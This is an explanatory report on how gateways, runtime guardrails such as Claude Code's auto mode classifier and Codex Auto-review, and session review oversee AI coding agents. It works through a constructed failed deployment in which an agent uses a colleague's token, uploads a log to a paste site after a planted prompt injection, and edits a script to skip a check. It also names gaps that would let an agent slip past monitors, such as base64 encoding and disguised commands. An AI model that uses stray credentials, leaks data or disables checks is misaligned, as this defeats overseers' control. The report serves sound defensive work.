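# Gateways, guardrails and after-the-fact review as oversight layers for AI coding tools

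## How a coding agent acts and where it can be checked

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to complete a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. Earlier assistants mostly suggested the next few lines as a developer typed, and the developer accepted or rejected them, so a person looked at every line. According to *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026), a guide from GitLab, whose platform hosts and deploys code, an agent can propose a change, call an outside tool, alter the deployment configuration and push the result, sometimes without a person reviewing each step.

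Organisations that give agents this freedom can still check them at three places. Gateways check network traffic. While the agent is working, guardrails check what it reads, writes and proposes to do. After-the-fact review examines the finished code or the session log. What each check can accomplish depends a good deal on how the agent's loop runs.

### From request to merge

A session begins with a request, such as "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", an example from Anthropic's developer documentation. The request goes first to the harness, the program around the model that supplies its tools and manages the text it receives. The harness adds standing instructions, a list of available tools and any earlier conversation, then sends everything to the model. In Codex, it does this through an ordinary web request to an address that the user can change (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent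 loop*).

The model then either writes a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or makes a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. In one of Bolin's examples, the tool call names the shell as the tool and gives it a command that prints the contents of a file. The command is only text until the harness runs it. The harness then appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again.

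In Anthropic's example, the model's first reply is a tool call to run the tests, and the harness returns three failures. The second reply calls a tool to read two files. The third edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now pass. The fourth contains no tool call, only a sentence reporting the fix, so the loop stops. Bigger jobs follow the same pattern for much longer; Bolin says there can be hundreds of tool calls between one user message and the next.

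When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that this can lose specific instructions from early in the session. The model and any check that reads only the current prompt could then both miss an early instruction such as "do not touch the production database".

Tool calls also take different routes. The harness carries out some of them itself, on the developer's machine. Others go to outside tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. According to the US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a client library turns the model's request into a protocol message, a server matches the message to a registered tool, and the result returns through the same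 chain. The route affects which protections apply. Codex can confine shell commands to a sandbox that limits the files and network addresses they can reach, but Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own limits.

After an agent writes code, the edits stay in a working copy until the agent or the developer opens a pull request (GitLab calls it a merge request), which is a proposal to add them to the shared code. Automated tests and security scanners run on the proposal, someone approves it, and the merge makes it part of the code that everyone uses. A later deployment puts it into service. GitLab recommends rules that set who must approve a change, regardless of whether a person or an agent opened it. But much of what an agent does never goes through this process. For example, a command that deletes a cloud database or uploads a file may not appear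 in the pull request.

### Where the three layers attach

A gateway is a proxy, a server that receives traffic and passes it on. A model gateway stands between the harness and the model provider. According to Anthropic, it authenticates the developer, applies access and budget rules, and forwards the request under the organisation's credential; it does not route other network traffic. A tool gateway stands between the harness and the tool servers. Databricks, which sells such a gateway, shows one in its *Tutorial* that rejects a coding agent's attempts to write to GitHub, including attempts to open pull requests. A shell command that the harness runs locally passes through neither gateway when it executes, although the model gateway will have carried the text requesting it.

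Guardrails work inside the agent's loop. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, restricts the term to mechanisms that act during execution, by allowing, denying, delaying, escalating or reshaping an action, and excludes later audits. Such a mechanism naturally sits between the proposed tool call and its execution. Claude Code offers hooks there, which are pieces of the organisation's own code that the harness runs before a tool. If a hook rejects the call, the harness does not execute it. The model receives the rejection instead of a result and typically tries another approach. Guardrails can also scan incoming material. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, screens both tool results and proposed actions. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) finds similar control points in Codex, GitHub Copilot and GitLab.

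After-the-fact review covers two activities that have little in common except timing. Code review examines a proposed change, usually before it is merged. Session review examines the session record, which is the stored log of user messages, tool calls and results, and sometimes the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code saves this record by default in a plain text file on the developer's machine. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how AI companies review their own agents' records. Other models read the transcripts and flag suspicious activity, and people judge the flagged cases.

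Code review and session review cannot replace each other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, that even a correct answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. Similarly, an agent can produce a flawless repair using a password it should not have used. A session record contains the agent's edits, but they are scattered among everything else, so a reviewer can better judge whether the new code is sound by reading the change itself. Code review comes after the agent's work but can still keep a bad change out of the shared code, whereas session review comes too late to stop the commands the agent ran.

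Product names do not match these divisions. Databricks' *AI governance guide* describes a single gateway that carries both model and MCP traffic and applies policies that the company also calls guardrails. Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a monitoring product for coding agents, has one component that blocks risky tool calls on the developer's machine and another that analyses activity across the organisation afterwards. Where and when each check runs is therefore a better basis for comparing layers than its label.

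### A deployment that goes wrong

A constructed example illustrates the differences. A team's software deploys automatically every night, and one night the deployment fails. A developer asks a coding agent to repair it.

1. The agent reads the deployment logs and a web page about the error.
2. It finds a colleague's access token, a string that works like a password, in a configuration file and uses it.
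3. It sends an error log to a public paste site, where anyone with the link can read it.
4. It edits the deployment script to skip a check that was failing.
5. It opens a pull request with the edited script.
6. The next day, another session reuses the token.

Steps 1 and 5 are ordinary work, and a check that stopped them would mostly be a nuisance. The other steps are plausible, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three similar cases adapted from the company's internal incident log. One agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Another tried to share a script through an outside service, GitHub Gist, for debugging. A third saw a deployment command fail a preliminary check and ran it again with an option that skips verification. The constructed agent instead writes the skip into the script, so it would apply to every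 later deployment, and reviewers can find it in the pull request.

Why would an agent do such things? The same Anthropic article names four possible reasons.

The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal and is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. One of Anthropic's examples is an agent using a credential it happened to find, as in step 2. The engineers call this behaviour tricky to catch because there is no hostile reasoning behind it, and the action looks like sensible problem-solving that goes beyond what the user permitted.

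The agent may make an honest mistake about how far an action's effects reach. It might wrongly believe that the whole team shares the token, or that the paste site is internal.

An attacker may have planted instructions in material that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. The web page in step 1 could contain an instruction for any agent reading it to post its error log at a certain address. In step 3, the agent would then post the log where the attacker can read it.

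Finally, the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. Such an agent might collect the token because access could be useful later, and use the repair as cover.

Sources disagree about how often the last of these occurs. Anthropic's engineers wrote that they did not see it in practice, though the company evaluates every model for it before release. Apollo Research says in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) that coding agents in production lie strategically to their users, delete data and go far beyond their instructions. This claim calls for some caution because it comes from a product announcement by a company that sells monitoring. The two claims also conflict less than they seem to. An agent that falsely says it ran the tests has lied, but it may only have been trying to finish the task, and deleting data or exceeding instructions is equally consistent with overeagerness.

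The cause makes almost no difference to a check that acts before execution, because Anthropic's answer in all four cases is to block the action. It matters afterwards, when someone has to decide what to repair. An overeager agent may only need narrower permissions. If the cause was a planted instruction, someone has to find the web page and every other session that read it. A misaligned model would cast doubt on all the work the organisation had given it.

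### Three properties and two error rates

Observability is how many of an agent's actions a layer can observe, and in how much detail. A log entry showing only that a shell command ran at 2 a.m. is a record of step 3, but it is of little use without the command itself. The NSA reports that many MCP implementations keep no logs or only minimal operational data.

To block an action, a control must stop it before it takes effect, and that moment varies. The error log in step 3 is disclosed as soon as the request reaches the paste site. The edit in step 4 does not affect the running service until someone merges and deploys it, so a reviewer may have hours to catch it. Claude Code can reverse its own file edits from saved copies, but Anthropic says this does not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. Koch uses the same difference to decide where controls belong. A control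 should act at run time when the harm must be prevented before execution, a machine can see the relevant facts by then, the rule is clear-cut and a mistake would be hard to undo. Where those conditions fail, Koch would rely more on later audit or human judgement. The conditions are sensible, but Koch presents them as a design method and has not yet tested it on real deployments.

Where a check attaches also limits how firmly it can block an action. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes a governance system for agents and rates the system's ability to intercept actions as strong when it runs inside the agent's program or through hooks, moderate at a gateway, and weak when it only receives reports after execution. These are the designers' own ratings, not measured results.

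Cross-conversation context is the information that a layer can combine from several sessions, users or agents. The example includes step 6 to show why this context matters. A new Claude Code session starts without the history of earlier ones, so a check limited to the second session would find a working token in use but might have no record of how the first session obtained it. Linking the two sessions requires some way to identify who was behind each. The NSA points out that MCP leaves it to implementers to link sessions to identities, while GitLab advises tying every agent action to the person who requested it.

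Error rates describe how well a check judges the actions that reach it. Anthropic defines the false-negative rate as the fraction of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the false-positive rate as the fraction of harmless actions that it blocks. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, 10 of them dangerous, and a check blocks 8 of the dangerous calls and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, its false-negative rate is 20% and its false-positive rate is 10%. Only about one in thirteen of the 107 blocked calls is dangerous, because harmless calls are far more common. A more lenient check would give a developer fewer blocked calls to review, but it would usually let more dangerous calls through.

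Neither rate counts actions that never reach the check. If the same agent took 10 more dangerous actions by a route the check does not cover, the false-negative rate measured at the check would still be 20%, but 12 of the 20 dangerous actions (60%) would have gone ahead.

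## Gateways: checks on network traffic

The two kinds of gateway receive different parts of an agent's work. In the failed deployment, the token from step 2 and the upload command from step 3 would both pass through a model gateway as text. A tool gateway would receive neither if the agent used ordinary shell commands.

### A request through a model gateway

Suppose the agent has read the configuration file that contains a colleague's token. To get the model's next action, the harness sends a request to the gateway's address. The request includes the developer's gateway key and, in Claude Code, a header that identifies the session. Its body contains the conversation so far, which now includes the token.

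The gateway first checks the key. Anthropic advises organisations to issue a separate key to each developer so that they can attribute usage to a person and revoke one person's access when they leave. The gateway then applies its rules, which may cover which models the developer can use, how much money remains in the budget, and whether the text contains anything forbidden. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude apps gateway for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud* describes daily, weekly and monthly spending limits for an organisation, a group or a single user. If the request passes, the gateway forwards it, relays the reply and writes a log entry.

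Log entries vary in detail. For a model request, the audit log of Anthropic's gateway records which provider served it and the status of the response. When a content filter fires, the log records the filter's name but not the matched text. Some gateways can store whole prompts and replies. *Internal Coding Agent Monitoring*, a post by the monitoring vendor Fiddler AI, advises against storing them by default because the logs would then retain secrets and source code. However, a log with only status codes would not show investigators that the token was in the request.

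Refusing a request is straightforward, but redacting one can cause errors. Fiddler AI's *AI Coding Tool Security Policies* recommends redaction as the default for secrets because the developer can keep working. But Anthropic tells gateway operators to inspect requests without modifying them. Some Claude Code features use a header together with matching fields in the body, and the provider returns an error if a gateway removes one without the other. The provider may also reject a request if earlier messages have changed since the model produced its previous reasoning. Claude Code then deletes that reasoning and retries, so the session continues with less of its history. A gateway might avoid this rejection by replacing a secret in the same way every time, but an organisation should test that before relying on it.

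Anthropic warns that ordinary web firewalls can also reject real sessions, even though short test requests pass. This happens when source code in a prompt matches a firewall's rules for detecting attacks on websites.

### A call through a tool gateway

A tool gateway handles a smaller and more precise message. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a study of which agent actions runtime controls check, gives the example of a request that names the tool `read_file` and supplies the path `/data/r.txt`. The gateway can inspect those fields and the headers, but it does not receive the developer's original request or the rest of the conversation unless the deployment adds them.

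If the agent uses a GitHub tool server to open the pull request in step 5, the harness sends the call to the gateway, which identifies the user and checks the tool and its arguments against a policy. Snowflake, which sells data software, says in *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026) that the policy should decide whether this agent may make this call with these parameters for this user. A rule might let agents open pull requests but not merge them. If the policy allows the call, the gateway adds the GitHub credential, forwards the call, checks the result and records what happened.

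Adding the credential at this point keeps it out of the developer's files and the model's context. This could have prevented step 2 if someone had also removed the old token from the configuration file.

Products differ in how they apply policy. Toyoda and colleagues describe Envoy AI Gateway as a chain of filters to which an organisation can attach its own policy modules. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit applies fixed rules to every tool call that reaches it and also scans tool definitions. The model reads these definitions, so a malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description. Another open-source gateway, agentgateway, can check calls sent over HTTP and also carry calls to local tool servers if the organisation routes them through it.

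The table compares what the two kinds of gateway can record and do. Individual products may offer less.

| | Model gateway | Tool gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer's key and, where the harness sends it, a session ID | User for whom the agent acts, if the deployment supplies it |
| Model, tokens and cost | Yes | Not part of a tool call |
| Prompts and replies | Yes, though the log may omit the text | Not part of a tool call |
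| Tool names and arguments | As text within the conversation | As separate fields in each routed call |
| Refuse | A model request or a whole reply | One tool call |
| Redact | Yes, with a risk of breaking features | Arguments and results |
| Rate-limit | Requests, tokens or spending | Calls |
| Remove a tool | Only by rewriting the model request | By omitting it from the list sent to the harness |
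| Hold for approval | Only within the harness's time limits | Possible with a check that runs before the call |

Approval is the least settled of these powers. Snowflake describes approval workflows for access to a tool server, not for individual calls. A check before each call could wait for a person's approval, but the harness would have to tolerate the delay. Anthropic says that Claude Code drops a completely silent connection after five to six minutes, so a model gateway that waits longer for approval would have to keep sending small signals to hold the connection open.

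A gateway may also be running before its policy takes effect. Before each measurement, Toyoda and colleagues sent an action the policy prohibited, and continued only after the control had blocked it and recorded the denial. Organisations could use the same test after changing a gateway's configuration.

### Why checking a reply delays it

Model providers usually stream a reply, including any tool calls, in small pieces as the model generates it. If a gateway forwards each piece immediately, it cannot take back the earlier pieces when a later one completes a password or a forbidden command. To check the whole reply before any of it reaches the harness, the gateway has to buffer it, storing the pieces until the model has finished.

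Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*, the documentation for its gateway's sensitive-data scanner, confirms that the product buffers replies in this way. Suppose a reply would normally begin after one second and finish after 40. With buffering, the developer sees nothing for 40 seconds and then receives the whole reply at once, only slightly later than it would otherwise have finished. An agent working overnight may therefore lose little time, but a developer watching the screen will notice the wait on every turn.

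Buffering can also make a reply fail. Anthropic says Claude Code stalls when a gateway holds back the complete response, and ends the stream if no data arrives before its timeout. During long reasoning, the provider may send only keep-alive signals. A gateway that buffers these signals can trigger the timeout, so it needs to pass them on or send its own.

For Claude Code users who need quick replies, Cloudflare suggests scanning only requests, or using a separate gateway for delay-sensitive traffic. Scanning only requests avoids the delay, but the gateway can't stop a proposed action before it runs. In step 3, the upload command reaches the harness in a reply. It first appears in a request on the next turn, alongside its result, when the log is already on the paste site.

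When response scanning is on and set to block, Cloudflare's gateway discards a matching reply and returns an error, so the harness never receives the tool call and cannot run it. Toyoda and colleagues classify proxies that handle only model traffic as providing no enforcement, but they relied on documentation and did not test this. Their classification seems too strict for a proxy that can withhold a reply, though it fits one that only routes requests and counts tokens.

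Still, a scanner for sensitive data does not reliably detect dangerous actions. The command in step 3 could upload `error.log` by name without containing any of the log's text, so the scanner would have nothing to match. Cloudflare's scanner also does not decode base64, a common way of writing files as plain characters, so an agent could get the log past the scan by encoding it first. If an administrator chooses to flag matches instead of blocking them, the original reply still goes through. A smaller gap is that the gateway serves stored replies without scanning them again, so a stricter policy may not affect an old reply until its storage period ends.

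### Can a model gateway see what the agent does?

One seller, Fiddler AI, gives conflicting accounts of what a gateway can see. In one post, it says that an AI gateway cannot see an agent's reasoning, its tool decisions or the incoming material that shaped them. In another, it says that a gateway for model and MCP traffic sees full requests and responses, including tool calls, and that no developer can opt out. The second product covers more traffic, which explains part of the difference. The company also uses the first post to promote adding records from the developer's machine and the second to promote enforcing policy at the gateway.

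Snowflake claims that an MCP gateway's log can capture an agent's full path, including its intent. MintMCP claims to trace every tool call, command and file access, a claim repeated in Help Net Security's launch report, *MintMCP’s governance platform helps organizations deploy, monitor, and secure AI agents*. MintMCP attributes this tracing to a monitoring component that it lists separately from its gateway. A tool gateway alone would miss the local commands.

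For a harness such as Claude Code, Fiddler AI's first claim is wrong about tool decisions and incoming material. The harness resends the conversation with each request, so whatever text the tool returned from the web page in step 1 goes to the model in a later request. The model's decision to upload the log comes back as a tool call in its reply. Both pass through the gateway as text, and Cloudflare says its scanner covers tool arguments and results when they appear in the message body.

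Fiddler AI partly concedes this in its own post, saying that a gateway may record malicious instructions from a tool but cannot establish that they caused the later action. That objection is more reasonable. Still, a reviewer who found an instruction to upload a log, followed immediately by the upload command, would have strong evidence of a connection. Records from the developer's machine could add details, but they would not prove what caused the model's choice either.

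A proposed command may also never run, because a hook may reject it or the developer may stop the session. The next request usually contains a result, but that result is the harness's report of what happened. Anthropic documents an optional header in which Claude Code lists the tools that ran and how long each took. The header is off by default for connections through an organisation's own gateway address and never contains file contents. Claude Code also omits it from some requests, so a missing header does not mean that no tools ran.

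Reasoning is harder to observe. Anthropic notes that the connection may carry only keep-alive signals while the model thinks, which leaves the gateway no text to inspect. Monitoring the developer's machine may not solve this, because the harness receives its replies from the same provider and cannot record reasoning that the provider never sends. Snowflake's claim about intent similarly needs more support than the contents of a tool call, since a file path rarely shows why the agent requested the file.

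How much of a session a gateway can check also depends on where the conversation history is stored. If the provider stores it and the harness sends only the newest message with a reference to the rest, a check on that request cannot read the earlier steps. Results from tools on the developer's machine still pass through the gateway once, so an organisation that stored every message could reconstruct much of the session. Results from tools on the provider's servers may not pass through the gateway at all.

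When an agent runs entirely on the vendor's computers, its model requests need not enter the organisation's network. The organisation would then have to use the vendor's own controls or logs. Anthropic says that the managed settings it offers for gateway deployments cannot turn off Claude Code's cloud sessions.

Developers can also go around a gateway. Anthropic says that its gateway does not force all model traffic through itself, and that a developer with a separate provider credential can still connect directly. This contradicts Fiddler AI's assurance that nobody can opt out, unless the organisation closes the other routes. It can do so in two ways:

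- It can block network access to the provider except from the gateway. This also breaks a safety check that Claude Code makes before fetching a web page, because that check contacts Anthropic directly, so the administrator has to turn the check off.
- It can use managed settings to make Claude Code refuse any destination except the gateway. This works on company-managed machines with a recent version of Claude Code, but it does not control a different coding tool or a developer's personal computer.

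Automated jobs need separate attention, because an organisation that secures every developer's laptop could still miss the agents that run without a developer present. Anthropic's gateway requires a person to sign in through a browser, so the company tells organisations to connect unattended build jobs directly to the provider. Other gateways can give those jobs a key.

### One component with every credential

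Gateways reduce the number of places where valuable credentials are stored. Without a gateway, every developer may hold a provider key, and tool credentials may sit in local configuration files. A gateway can store the real credentials while developers use temporary ones. But someone who takes over the gateway may gain access to everything behind it.

An attacker who controls Anthropic's gateway gets a provider key and can also send settings to developers' computers, including hooks that run shell commands. Anthropic compares this power to control of the system that manages company laptops. Claude Code asks for approval before accepting settings that can run commands. At sign-in, it also refuses to use a gateway with a public internet address unless an administrator has declared that address range part of the internal network. Anthropic still leaves the security of the gateway's host to the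 customer. The gateway cannot revoke a single session, so if one is stolen, an administrator must either wait for it to expire or replace the signing secret, which ends every session.

Attackers can reach gateway software through its supply chain. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source model gateway, to PyPI, the public Python package repository where LiteLLM publishes its releases. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that both versions contained code in the gateway's server program that searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to an address that LiteLLM did not control. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) independently confirms the credential-stealing releases and traces them to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its release process.

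The length of the exposure is disputed. LiteLLM says the packages were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Integrity360, a security company, places the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. It also says FutureSearch (2026), the group that first reported the compromise to PyPI, discovered it at 11:48. If that time is right, LiteLLM's figure is too short. LiteLLM itself warns that anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 may be affected. This longer period is safer for organisations to use when checking their systems.

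None of these accounts reports that the attackers intercepted prompts or changed model replies. The malware stole secrets from machines that installed the package, including those where another program had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. But a gateway host is an unusually valuable target for such malware because it may hold an entire organisation's provider credentials.

LiteLLM says that its official Docker image, a ready-made package for running the gateway, was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions. Pinning protects against a bad new release but also delays good ones. Anthropic warns operators of its own gateway that they will not receive security fixes until they update the version they have chosen.

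The gateway can also be a single point of failure even without an attack. Anthropic's gateway uses a database for sign-ins and spending limits. If the database goes down, the gateway can still process requests from people who have already signed in, but its default health check reports that it is not ready. A network that sends traffic only to healthy servers will then cut everyone off. An administrator can let requests continue without the usual spending limit for a grace period, or configure the gateway to refuse requests until the limit works again.

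## Guardrails: checks on inputs, outputs and proposed actions

A tool gateway would miss the upload command in step 3 of the failed deployment, but the harness has to run that command, so a guardrail in the harness can stop it.

An input check examines what the model is about to read, such as the web page in step 1. An output check examines the text the model writes, such as a message to the developer that quotes a password, and only has to determine whether the text itself is acceptable. An action check examines a tool call before the harness carries it out. A tool call is also text the model has written, but an action check has to predict what running it would do.

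### From chatbots to shell commands

Input and output checks began as content moderation for chatbots. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) is a language model trained to sort prompts and replies into categories of harmful content. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails (2023) lets developers write rules that limit how a conversation may proceed and can also cover tool calls.

A text classifier of this kind can misjudge a shell command. Yang (2026) argues in *AgentTrust* that Llama Guard's verdict on `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on a computer, would depend on the surrounding text, even though the deletion is irreversible in any context. A moderation model could also mistakenly allow a command that uploads `error.log`, because the command contains no threats or abuse.

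Fixed text patterns are not enough either. In another of Yang's examples, a command stores `rm` in a variable and then runs the variable, so a filter for `rm -rf` does not match it. Patterns can also miss commands that nobody tried to disguise. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with `git push` will not match `git -C <dir> push`, which pushes from another directory. AgentTrust, the open-source tool that Yang describes, rewrites disguised commands into plainer forms, then applies 170 rules, and can pass unclear cases to a language model. Claude Code and Codex use a language model for most decisions that need judgement.

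### Which actions auto mode checks

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer before most edits and commands. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since August 14.

Auto mode also has an input check. When a tool returns a file, a web page or the output of a command, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans it for attempts to take control of the agent. If the probe finds one, it adds a warning before passing the result to the agent. In step 1, the agent would still read the planted instruction, along with a reminder to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. If the agent obeyed the instruction anyway, the action check would have to stop it.

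Proposed actions go through three tiers, which Anthropic designed so that routine work does not wait for the classifier:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run at once. So do commands that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends any advance approval broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for every command that starts with `python`.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the developer can review them later through version control.
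3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, new sub-agents and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, adds exceptions. For example, edits to Claude Code's own configuration go to the classifier even when the file is inside the project. Narrow approvals, such as one for `npm test`, still skip the classifier, and Anthropic admits that a destructive argument could get through this way. An organisation can close that gap with a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, but each command then has to wait for the check.

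In the failed deployment, reading the configuration file falls into the first tier and editing the deployment script into the second. The classifier first runs when the agent uses the token or tries to upload the log. It may also catch the edit when the agent later pushes the script, since the edit remains in the transcript and the current rules forbid disabling automated checks.

### How the classifier reaches a verdict

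The classifier works in two stages. First it gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the classifier reads the same material again, with instructions to reason carefully before deciding. Anthropic found that this second reading removes most false alarms but also lets a few more dangerous actions through. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

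The classifier's instructions tell it to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should consider the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands together, the classifier should treat them as one action.

Its default block rules fall into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
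- weakening security, for instance by turning off logging
- trusting things without good reason, such as code from an unknown repository
- bypassing review or interfering with other people's work

Anthropic has since added many specific rules, including one that stops the agent from altering Claude Code's session transcripts. This matters to anyone who reviews them later.

Exceptions allow some harmless actions that would otherwise match a block rule, such as installing packages that the project already lists. By default, the classifier treats everything as outside the organisation except the working directory and the remote repositories configured when the session began. Remotes added during the session still count as outside, so the agent cannot make a destination acceptable by adding it as a remote.

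According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the current version applies the rules in a fixed order. Hard blocks come first, and nothing the user says can lift them. The built-in hard block covers data exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data. A developer who wants to do something it forbids has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Soft blocks come next, and either an exception or an explicit request can override them. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the history on the remote repository, but "clean up the repo" does not.

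Judging consent is harder than spotting danger. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the risk but misclassified something the user had said as permission.

Administrators can also weaken these rules by accident. The rules are written in ordinary prose, and adding one without a marker for the defaults replaces the whole built-in list for that category. A developer's personal exception can override the organisation's soft block. Anthropic recommends a deny rule in managed settings, which applies before the classifier, for any action that must never happen. The same recommendation applies to a boundary that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", because the classifier enforces it only while the message is still in the transcript, and compaction may remove it.

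### What the classifier does not read

The classifier reads the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent also follows. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose, tool results and simple lookup calls, such as file reads, from the classifier's input.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it cannot sway the check. An agent might write that the user had already approved a deletion, or that a branch was its own, and a classifier given that text might allow the action because of it. Tool results are withheld because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose the web page in step 1 contains an instruction to post the agent's error log. The classifier doesn't receive the page, only the agent's attempt to send a log to a public site that the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to refuse.

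Anthropic also tried other combinations, and adding the prose and results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When shown only tool calls, the classifier let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things users had plainly requested.

As a result, the classifier often cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never gave that name, the agent may have found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better resistance to prompt injection.

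The token in step 2 raises the same problem. The classifier's input includes the command that contains the token, but not the file the token came from or any record that the agent read that file. The default rules let an agent read credentials from a project's `.env` file and send them to the matching service, so the use of a colleague's token could look ordinary.

Later versions restore some of the missing information. Before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic also has the classifier block a forced deletion when the target is a variable whose value appeared only in earlier command output. The agent can retry with the full path written out, which shows the classifier what the command would delete but not why the agent chose it.

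An organisation can also attach a note to a tool result for the classifier to read. The note should contain facts that the organisation's own code has established, because text copied from the result could pass a planted instruction to the classifier.

Anthropic ignores auto mode rules in a project's settings files because a repository could otherwise include its own exceptions. But the classifier does read the project's CLAUDE.md, which usually comes with the repository too. Organisations would be wise to review changes to that file as they would changes to a security policy.

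The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode can mistake a public repository for a private one when it checks a push. According to the configuration guide, it assumes that a repository is private unless the repository's host and name suggest otherwise, or the conversation contains evidence that the classifier can read. If the agent looks up the repository and the answer is "public", the classifier sees the lookup command but not the answer. This gap can be easy to miss because Anthropic's August announcement says that auto mode checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. A company with public repositories should therefore name them in its auto mode settings.

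### When one agent hands work to another

Claude Code can start sub-agents, each of which takes on part of a task. A sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message. For example, a user might ask for help tidying a project, and the main agent might tell a sub-agent to delete every old branch. A classifier given only the sub-agent's session would treat the deletion as something the user requested.

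For this reason, the classifier checks the instruction before the sub-agent starts, while it can still compare the instruction with the user's own words. Anthropic's engineering article presents this check as part of auto mode's design, but according to the company's documentation, versions before 2.1.178 did not perform it.

While the sub-agent works, each of its actions goes through the usual rules. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case something it read redirected it partway through. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the top of the results but still delivers them. The warning cannot undo the sub-agent's actions, but it may keep the main agent from relying on the work. Since version 2.1.222, the classifier has also checked messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them.

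### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal in place of a result and can try something else, as it can after a hook's rejection. The original design also gave the agent the reason, but Anthropic now says that most sessions return only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". Withholding the reason makes it harder for an evasive agent to learn how to reword its request, but also leaves a well-meaning agent with less information for finding an allowed alternative.

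After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval. In an unattended run, there is usually nobody to ask. Claude Code originally ended the process when such a run reached either limit. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so the limits no longer stop an agent that keeps trying. Claude Code runs a hook on each refusal, which an organisation could use to alert someone.

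### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent starts from the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and can usually touch only the current workspace. Inside those limits, it works without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer steps in only where Codex would otherwise stop and ask a person. This happens when the agent:

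- asks to run a command with more access than the sandbox gives it
- tries to reach a network address that the sandbox or policy blocks
- edits a file outside the permitted folders
- calls an outside tool that requires approval
- opens a new website in the browser

If the organisation has set Codex never to ask for approval, the reviewer has nothing to review. The sandbox also keeps the reviewer's workload small. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer refused seven.

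The reviewer is a separate Codex agent whose only job is to decide on the request. Trębacz and colleagues separate the roles because the main agent is trained to finish its task and may therefore treat the need for approval as one more obstacle. In April 2026, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

It reads the exact action that needs approval and a shortened transcript containing the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though OpenAI says it rarely does. According to OpenAI, it can approve a low-risk action by itself, or a high-risk one if the user has sufficiently authorised it. Its policy is meant to stop agents from leaking secrets, hunting for credentials, seriously weakening security or causing irreversible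 damage.

After a refusal, the main agent receives the reviewer's explanation and an instruction not to pursue the same result by indirect means. It must find a safer approach or stop and ask the user. In the sample, the agent found another approach after four of the seven refusals and asked the user after the other three. Codex reports a timeout separately, with a note to the agent that a timeout does not prove the action was unsafe.

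A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy does not let users authorise that kind of action.

### Two choices about context

The table sets out the main differences between the two designs.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check | Most actions other than lookups, project edits and narrowly approved commands | A request to leave the sandbox or use something that needs approval |
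| Agent's visible prose | Removed | Included |
| Tool results | Removed, apart from selected facts | Relevant results included |
| Explanation to the agent | Usually a fixed text | The reviewer's reasons |
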